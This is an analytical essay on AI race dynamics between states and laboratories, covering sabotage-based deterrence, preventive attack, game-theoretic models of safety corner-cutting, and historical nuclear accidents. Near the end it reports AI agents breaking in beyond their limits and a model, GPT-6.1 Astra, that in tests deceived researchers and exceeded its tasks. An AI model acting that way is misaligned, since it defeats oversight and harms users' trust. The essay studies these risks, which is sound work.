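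Keeping the arrangement stable would take a lot of work. Each side must know that the other is able and willing to attack, and understand the steps of escalation well enough not to mistake a warning for the start of a war. Data centres must also remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings against fortifying them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Building data centres far from cities would reduce deaths in a strike. Each side must be able to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service, perhaps through inspections by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules. Finally, large stocks of chips must be kept from groups that no threat would deter.

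These requirements conflict with containment. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want laboratories to pursue RAND's Security Level 5, which should stop even the most capable states from stealing weights. Security that strong would also make it hard for China to watch or disrupt a laboratory, and opening the laboratory enough to reassure China would make its weights easier to steal.

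### Would a rival notice in time?

MAIM needs a red line, an act that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis examines the proposal for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He argues that a red line works only if nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing it, and if the other side can see them cross. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would meet both conditions, because the fleet would be plainly visible. Automated research meets both conditions poorly. A state that waited until it was under way would have almost no time left, and companies are approaching it gradually, so it is hard to say whether China should threaten to attack when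 AI leads 40% of a company's research, 70%, or only all of it.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify a war. Companies also cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge a model's capabilities from a distance.

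Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage could force a rival to accept inspections. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a secret project it cannot detect. It might have to threaten other targets to gain access. He would therefore set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which rivals can see. This would mean losing or delaying many benefits of AI. Large concentrations of chips also already exist, so it is late to set a red line there.

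Visible signs can also mislead. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud service. Analysts could also make the opposite mistake and miss a new algorithm that needs no unusual hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the company was publishing its work. More intensive spying could reduce such errors, but the target might reasonably conclude that the spies had come to steal the technology.

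False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each year of crossing the threshold that would prompt an attack. Suppose also that intelligence agencies have a 90% chance of detecting a crossing, and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm in a year without one. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

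Even these error rates are optimistic. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and internal records, but could still give only a wide range for how much the company's research had sped up. Rendall and colleagues note that countries cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes and missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is stronger. Both might then enter a war expecting to win.

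In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence under most projections, which should leave time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit.

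The first reply is plausible, given how long it takes to train a model. The second is weaker. A country knows at once when its power grid has failed, however vague its threats were beforehand, but with AI it may not know whether the forbidden act has happened. A private company might also cross the line before its own government noticed.

### Could sabotage stop a determined project?

In the worked example, attacking made sense only if it stopped the rival's rise. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow it. Developers monitor a training run closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In tabletop exercises he describes in the MIRI essay, American and Chinese players often secretly sabotaged each other's projects,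 and both projects continued at a slower pace. A delay could still help a state that used it to catch up.

Missiles would do more damage but might not reach enough targets. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls a critique he wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The threat of such strikes is therefore hard to believe.

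Wildeford and Delaney warn that developers could also make a project harder to find and destroy by training across many sites or in hardened underground data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that building underground takes three to five times as long, that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and that rivals could interfere during construction. For now the evidence favours Hendrycks and colleagues, since training runs spread over the internet are still tiny compared with the leading ones. But that gap has been narrowing, and a project that depends on a few enormous buildings in 2026 may no longer need them by 2031.

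An attacker also has to consider how the United States might respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review said the country might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. According to Delaney, China also seems to have no way to fire its long-range missiles at the United States without leaving Americans unsure whether they carry nuclear warheads. A conventional missile strike on a data centre in Texas could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war until the missile landed.

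Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim of an AI-enabled attack might not know who was responsible, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter for MAIM, because it works by disabling a project, and a laboratory can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. This is a good answer if the only aim is to disable the project. But they also want early attacks to show a rival that it has gone too far, and an anonymous attack cannot do that clearly. A laboratory whose training run collapses might mistake sabotage for a software fault, or blame China for an ordinary fault.

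Rehman and his colleagues raise a more basic objection. A state that gives up its project under threat loses the same thing it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope to finish first. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even partial deterrence can be useful. Threats aimed at fully automated research could push a developer towards safer methods, and preparing for attacks would use up money otherwise available for research. This lowers the aim considerably, from preventing a race to making it slower and less reckless.

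Mazarr considers the doctrine itself dangerous. He and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching for signs of a breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal, which adds communication and inspections. They have a point, since both governments would spy on each other and prepare cyberattacks anyway. But a public doctrine could also make officials more willing to attack by presenting sabotage as a normal and legitimate response.

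By contrast, Mazarr wants the United States and China to commit formally not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise emphasise resilience over winning or restricting the race. Promises not to attack are hard to make credible, but strong defences work even if the promises are broken.

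Hendrycks and his co-authors would see the same defences as evidence of a bid for dominance. They and Mazarr disagree largely about how fast AI will advance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, none of which would give one country control of the world. If he is right, data centres that can survive an attack make everyone calmer. But rivals would have to attack before the defences were complete if a protected project could pull far ahead within months.

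### Why preventive attacks are rare

States have often considered preventive attacks and decided against them. Hendrycks and colleagues recall, for example, that the United States thought seriously about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (later retitled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*), a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, applies this problem to AI and sets out the variables that increase or reduce the pressure to attack. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, summarizes their conclusion in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, as being that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

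Before attacking, leaders would have to believe that AI will be powerful, that their rival is close to success, that an attack would work, that they could survive the response, and that they have no safer way to catch up. Leaders seldom hold all these beliefs at once, which helps explain why such attacks are rare. Delaney makes a similar calculation for MAIM. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are personal guesses, and he treats them as largely independent, although American leaders would presumably be more likely to back down if the sabotage had worked well.

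Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving itself ever faster.

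Clark points out that experts who explain to leaders how much AI could change the balance of power may also persuade them that a preventive attack is worthwhile. Keeping leaders ignorant would hardly solve this, since they might panic when they found out. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary published in Spanish, uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger could either make the pressure to act especially strong or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

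War games offer some evidence that the danger is real. Katzke and Futerman cite one about the race to superintelligence in which the states that were behind regularly entered direct military conflict. Players risk no lives, however, so such games may well exaggerate the danger. Outside war games, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already in conflict with the United States. Starting a war to stop another country's research would be a much bigger step.

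Neither government currently seems to be preparing for that step. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. This could change quickly if forecasts of automated research in 2027 prove correct and China is still some months behind.

### Is racing a prisoner's dilemma?

A country that fears an attack could avoid provoking one by holding back, but only if it trusted its rivals to hold back too. People often describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does.

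The tables show how the games differ. In each cell, the first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's. The numbers for the trust dilemma come from Katzke and Futerman.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
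| **A races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only difference is the payoff for racing alone, which is 2 in the first table and 12 in the second. In the trust dilemma, if B holds back, A gets 10 by also holding back but only 2 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. It races only if it expects B to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each.

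Katzke and Futerman argue that the payoff must be low for a country that races alone to build superintelligence. People who want to race believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project, losing control of the system would be catastrophic, and the few people directing it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

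If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, A expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so a treaty could work with quite imperfect inspections. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back, and at 9.9 the threshold rises to about 91%.

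Both governments would also have to see the payoffs this way. If American leaders were confident that they could control a superintelligence and protect the project from attack, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would race whatever China did. China would then race as well, even if its leaders would have much preferred mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a government sees a 10% risk of human extinction from its own project but goes ahead because it sees a 20% chance that China will otherwise build superintelligence.

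Other RAND researchers reach a less hopeful result. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can either develop human-level AI at a normal pace or speed up by neglecting safety. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, each speeds up, although both might gain by slowing down together. If the risks are greater, the countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

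The models differ partly because they allow different choices. In Abraham and colleagues' game, one of the two countries is certain to build the technology, so restraint only makes the technology safer and may let the rival win. For Katzke and Futerman, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. A government's choice may therefore depend on whether it thinks development can be stopped.

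Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, since the project would need the very largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. That was reasonable in 2024, but by 2026 automated research was growing inside companies that sell ordinary AI services, and the models that wrote code for customers also wrote code for their own successors. China could therefore count a laboratory's chips without learning what share of them was used to develop the next model.

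### Taiwan

China could slow American AI without attacking the United States. A blockade or invasion of Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips from TSMC's factories there. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would increase the chance of a crisis over the island turning into war. Triolo makes a similar point in The Cairo Review and blames the danger on the belief in Washington that whoever develops human-level AI first will win everything.

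Export controls may have removed one reason for China not to attack Taiwan. When Chinese companies could buy the best Taiwanese chips, a war that closed the factories would have set back their own AI too. The United States has since cut off much of that supply, so a war would now do less damage to Chinese AI, although China would still lose the many ordinary chips it buys from Taiwan.

Stopping Taiwan's chip factories would be a poor way to halt a sudden breakthrough. The chips already in American data centres would keep working, so a laboratory that was improving its AI mainly through better software could continue for months or years. Losing the factories would matter much more if further progress depended on new chips. China would then have a reason to act early, well before anyone knew whether American AI would give its owner a decisive lead.

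A war over Taiwan could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI and then lead to attacks on AI data centres. Delaney thinks that attacking data centres in the United States would seem much less outlandish once fighting had started. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States make more of its advanced chips at home. This would protect its supply, but if the United States no longer needed Taiwan's factories, it might be less willing to defend the island, and Chinese leaders might then expect to lose less by invading.

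## Does racing make accidents more likely?

Competition between a few holders of self-improving AI could cause a disaster even if none of them attacks another. If each fears that a rival will build a better system first, they may all cut back on safety work to keep up, leaving the first very powerful system poorly tested.

The race for the atomic bomb is an early example. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some of them remained uneasy until the first test in 1945. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the Americans' haste partly to their uncertainty about Germany's progress. Germany was far behind, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known this. But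 Germany surrendered two months before the test, so fear of losing the race cannot fully explain the haste.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this worry into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

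A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability *µ* represents how much skill matters. A team can gain at most 1 point by abandoning all precautions, so cutting corners will seldom change who wins if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it nearly always could if they range only from 0 to 0.5.

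Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own level of safety while the others keep theirs. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than a rival winning, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering safety only makes its AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

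If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses a safety level *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so more capable teams are more careful.

If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap *Δ* between the two best teams, and the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*. The second team could overtake the leader only by lowering its own safety so far that it would do no better than by letting the leader win. In all three cases, *s* cannot exceed 1.

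The table gives the chance of disaster when two fiercely hostile teams (*e* = 1) have capabilities between 0 and 1.5. It covers two particular pairs of teams and the average over all possible pairs.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Capabilities 1.2 and 0.8 | Capabilities 1.4 and 0.2 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Their own capability | Half its capability | 40% | 30% | 50% |
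| Both capabilities | The gap, up to 1 | 60% | 0% | 52% |

Public knowledge makes the close race much more dangerous because the leader can see the other team just behind it. The uneven race becomes completely safe because the weaker team cannot win even if it takes no precautions.

### Rivals, hostility and skill

Changing one assumption at a time shows what else matters. The next table gives average risks from the same formulas.

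| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams instead of two | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Half the hostility (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Skill twice as important (*µ* = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |

More teams usually mean more danger, since each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams are then the ones that take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

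Less hostility between rivals never increases the risk of an accident, and neither does making skill more important. It is hard to change how much skill a technology requires, but rivals can reduce hostility by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that the teams were safest when they knew nothing. The last row of the table helps explain why more knowledge can be harmful. If teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If teams know every team's capability, the winner can be dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability, which happens more often. When hostility is low, however, public knowledge can be slightly safer than private knowledge, as the third row shows.

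Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for AI, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model is useful mainly for seeing which changes raise or lower risk, and the direction of some effects depends on its assumptions. For instance, it assumes that precautions only slow a team down, that each team chooses its level of safety once, and that the team with the best score always wins.

### What changes when luck matters

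Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the last of these assumptions. In their model of two states, a state with a score lead of *g* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mg*)). Here e is the mathematical constant, not hostility, and *m* is what they call the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

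This change partly reverses the finding about information. In the main example, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when *m* is above about 6. When *m* is lower, the race is less decisive, and a leader with a close rival gains little by cutting corners on safety because luck may decide the result anyway. Both states therefore become more careful, and a state that learns it is far behind may stop competing. Ignorance of one's own capability is still never more dangerous than private knowledge of it.

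Whether governments should disclose what their AI can do therefore depends partly on how decisive the race is, which is uncertain because an intelligence explosion is uncertain. If a lead of a few weeks in automated research would grow before anyone could copy it, *m* is high, and news that two rivals are level could be dangerous. Disclosure should help if the lead would soon disappear through copying or bad luck, because *m* is then low.

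Governments' beliefs about *m* matter as much as its true value. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could lead states to take needless risks. Their example in 2023 was excitement over language models, when the experts they cited thought human-level AI was decades away. That example is less convincing now, but a government could still overestimate the value of a small lead.

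They also consider the case where the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. This is closer to AI in 2026, when any leading laboratory could have a serious accident during training, whether or not it was ahead. Risk rises in this case, partly because each state gets only some of the benefit of its own care and so takes fewer precautions. Similarly, even a government that greatly fears a disaster will lower its standards if it is racing one that doesn't.

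### Do leaders or followers cut corners?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, shows that this too can be reversed. In their model, states can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is very weak, the one behind waits unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it may take the risk of using a technology it does not yet understand. Catching up would then make it more careful, because it would no longer need to take that risk.

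The same paper warns that safety research can backfire. For example, two rivals might both consider a military AI system with a 20% chance of causing a disaster too dangerous to use. If researchers reduce the chance to 10%, one side might decide to use it, and the actual risk would rise from zero to 10%. Economists call this risk compensation. The objection is weaker where owners already use their most powerful systems, as AI companies largely do inside their own laboratories, because safety work then reduces a risk they are already taking.

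Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired 338 participants. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate payoff, but raised the player's chance of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

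The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. They found no difference between the groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and people's measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The state of the race did predict their choices. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe moves more often, and in the fullest statistical model the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one.

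These patterns support the idea that followers cut corners, but the researchers looked for them only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt everyone, which gives each holder less reason to be careful than these players had.

### Seeing a rival stop

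The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot react to one another once the race has begun. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which improves a dangerous technology until it decides to stop for good. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still advancing. A firm continues as long as further progress raises its profits faster than it raises the danger.

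One of their examples shows how much rivalry can increase the risk. If the two firms always split the market equally, both stop after about 1.0 units of time, with a 22% chance that a disaster has already occurred. If the firm with the better technology wins a larger share, both may continue to about 3.5 units, and the chance rises to 78%. These figures are illustrative. The stopping times also reflect only the firms' own losses, so the public, which would suffer in a disaster too, would presumably want even firms that share equally to stop sooner.

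The firms eventually stop because each can see immediately when the other has stopped. Past a certain point, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will prefer to stop too. But if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the other continues. Both may therefore continue until disaster is certain, even though each would prefer that both stopped.

Trust also affects whether firms stop. If each firm strongly suspects that its rival would not stop under any circumstances, neither stops. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster news about a rival can do harm, because a firm may wait for proof that the rival has stopped instead of stopping itself. Only very fast news removes this temptation.

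Knowing whether a rival has stopped makes it safer to hold back, although knowing the rival's capability can make a close race fiercer. Inspectors could in principle confirm that a training run had halted without revealing how capable the model was, which would avoid much of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

### How secrecy affects accidents

Real organisations, unlike the teams in these models, often don't know how much risk they are taking. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The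 operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling.

A laboratory where thousands of AI agents rewrite training software and start experiments fits Perrow's description well. Racing would make it fit better, because even managers who keep every safety test may remove the pauses between steps that allow time to notice problems.

Other researchers were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and concluded that constant training, backup systems and a strong safety culture can keep accidents very rare. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. That history should have been a good case for the optimists, since everyone involved knew how much harm a mistake could do.

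Sagan found a long series of near-misses. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove towards the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

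Some safeguards created new dangers. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. It was flying there so that its crew could report whether the radar station was under attack. If it had hit the station, commanders in the United States might have lost contact with the bomber and the station at once, as they would have in a Soviet strike.

Sagan thought that luck played a large part in preventing a nuclear explosion in these incidents, though an optimist could credit the safeguards. He also found that the armed forces learned less from their mistakes than they should have, because people had reasons to hide errors from their superiors, and secrecy kept one unit's lessons from reaching others.

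Secrecy can conceal even fatal accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992.

Disclosure has already proved useful in the AI industry. If OpenAI had not announced its models' break-ins in July 2026, Anthropic might have taken much longer to look for break-ins by its own models. American aviation has had a standing system for disclosure since 1976. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and NASA publishes the lessons without naming the pilots.

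Secrecy slows imitation, which can reduce the number of teams in a race. Publishing safety research may speed imitation and increase that number. For example, researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also helped turn language models into successful products. Companies could reduce this problem by sharing reports of what went wrong while keeping their training methods private, although a detailed account of how an agent escaped a sandbox might help attackers.

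Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical cases in which secrecy had opposite effects. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race with its rivals. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about a missile force that outsiders could not inspect, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. These cases suggest that a state may race hardest when it cannot clearly judge a rival's capabilities, but they illustrate the model without testing it, and a missile build-up is not itself an accident.

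### Forty-three strategy games

Some of the same behaviour appears in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which people act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 games, played between 2020 and 2024, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these were hard to maintain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could completely change the course of a game.

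The games are weak evidence about how often real races would end badly. The findings come from the impressions of the people who ran them, and there was no comparison group in which players had no reason to race. The designers had also decided beforehand how dangerous hasty development would be. Players also have much less at stake than a president, who may lose office or fear for the country's survival after losing a race. The games are more useful for finding problems that the mathematical models leave out, such as an agreement that collapses because a company and its government want different things.

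### Can a holder slow down without losing its place?

The heads of two leading laboratories have said they would like to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would favour a pause if every competitor joined it, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

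Six months later, many of their employees asked for help with this problem in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins by its agents. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, and Willison (2026) gives a later figure of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

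The letter asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). It did not call for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

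The letter supports part of the racing account, since people inside the race said they needed outside help to leave it. It also suggests many of them would prefer mutual restraint to winning, which makes cooperation easier than in a prisoner's dilemma. But signing a letter requires little of them. Amodei had also recently called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, according to Willison, so he wanted to slow Anthropic's followers as well as the frontier.

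Governments may be harder to persuade. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a government can pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A government that thought the risk was 1% would have much less reason to pause.

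OpenAI gave a more concrete example of restraint in September, when it called off the October launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes this as a delay, while Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports a cancellation. In internal tests, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. According to TMTPost's Chinese news report *OpenAI推迟模型发布，凸显人工智能安全的竞争成本*, it was better than its predecessor at difficult tasks but worse at staying within its limits and reporting honestly on what it had done.

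This is evidence against the simplest version of the racing account, in which competition always overrides caution, and against the assumption that precautions only slow a team down. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers do not want an agent that lies to them or opens their applications without permission. Competition may protect the public less well from a fault that customers would never notice, such as a slightly higher chance that the model will sabotage research on its successor.

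The decision was also a fairly small sacrifice. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so it still had new products to sell, and at the end of the year it remained one of the three companies with the strongest public models. A company can also use a model for research while withholding it from customers. OpenAI had paused training at the same time, which was a more direct sacrifice in the race to build self-improving AI.

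How much of its lead a developer loses by pausing depends on how fast its rivals are moving. Suppose the leader is ahead by what used to be twelve months of progress. If it stopped, a rival working at the old pace would catch up in a year, while one that had automated its research and worked three times as fast would catch up in four months. A one-month pause would use up a twelfth of the lead in the first case and a quarter in the second, so a leader loses less of its lead by slowing down before its rivals have self-improving AI.

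A company that relies on distilling other laboratories' models is less of a threat to a laboratory that pauses, because it cannot overtake by imitation alone. OpenAI would therefore risk more by pausing if Anthropic continued than if such a company did. An agreement to pause among the few laboratories that can advance the frontier independently would remove much of this risk, provided each could quickly see whether the others had stopped.

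## What changes when many actors hold the technology?

A few laboratories might agree to pause, but hundreds of companies, governments and private groups probably could not. People disagree about whether spreading the technology this widely would make disaster more likely. Some expect more caution, because every holder would have to fear the others and none could dominate. Others expect more accidents, weaker control and, sooner or later, a holder who does something terrible. Political scientists have had much the same argument about nuclear weapons.

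### Waltz and Sagan

Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, made the optimistic case for spread. States start wars when they expect to win with bearable losses, and they often miscalculate. Waltz thought nuclear weapons made such miscalculation unlikely, since any leader can see what a few surviving warheads would do to a country's cities. In his view, leaders need not be wise or even especially rational, as long as they care about losses. Even a small arsenal would be enough, because an attacker facing ten real warheads and ten dummies could never be sure of destroying all the real ones. Waltz also expected new nuclear states to guard their weapons well, because an accidental launch could bring retaliation. He concluded that gradual spread was "better than no spread and better than rapid spread".

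Scott Sagan, who had studied near-misses in the American arsenal, replied in *More Will Be Worse*, his half of a book debating Waltz. He argued that the organisations that control nuclear weapons follow rigid routines, pursue their own interests and hide mistakes. Deterrence is stable only if nobody attacks while a rival is still building its first weapons, if enough weapons would survive an attack, and if none goes off by accident. Sagan expected new nuclear states to have particular trouble with all three, since many have weak civilian control of the armed forces and little money for safety. After the Gulf War of 1991, for example, inspectors found that Iraq's design called for so much uranium that a bomb built to it might have exploded on the workbench.

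After India and Pakistan exploded nuclear devices in May 1998, both men's arguments could be compared with events in South Asia. *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* (Sagan, 2001) describes how, just before Pakistan's tests, Pakistani intelligence officers warned their prime minister that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to bomb the test site, but no attack came. A year later the two countries fought a war near Kargil in Kashmir, although one scholar had called it an ironclad law that nuclear states do not fight each other. In January 2001 the manager of an Indian missile plant accidentally launched a conventional missile during an official inspection, killing a colleague.

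Nuclear weapons didn't prevent the Kargil war, but they may have limited it. Waltz's supporters can answer that the war stayed small. India kept its troops on its own side of the Line of Control, and Pakistan agreed to withdraw after about two months.

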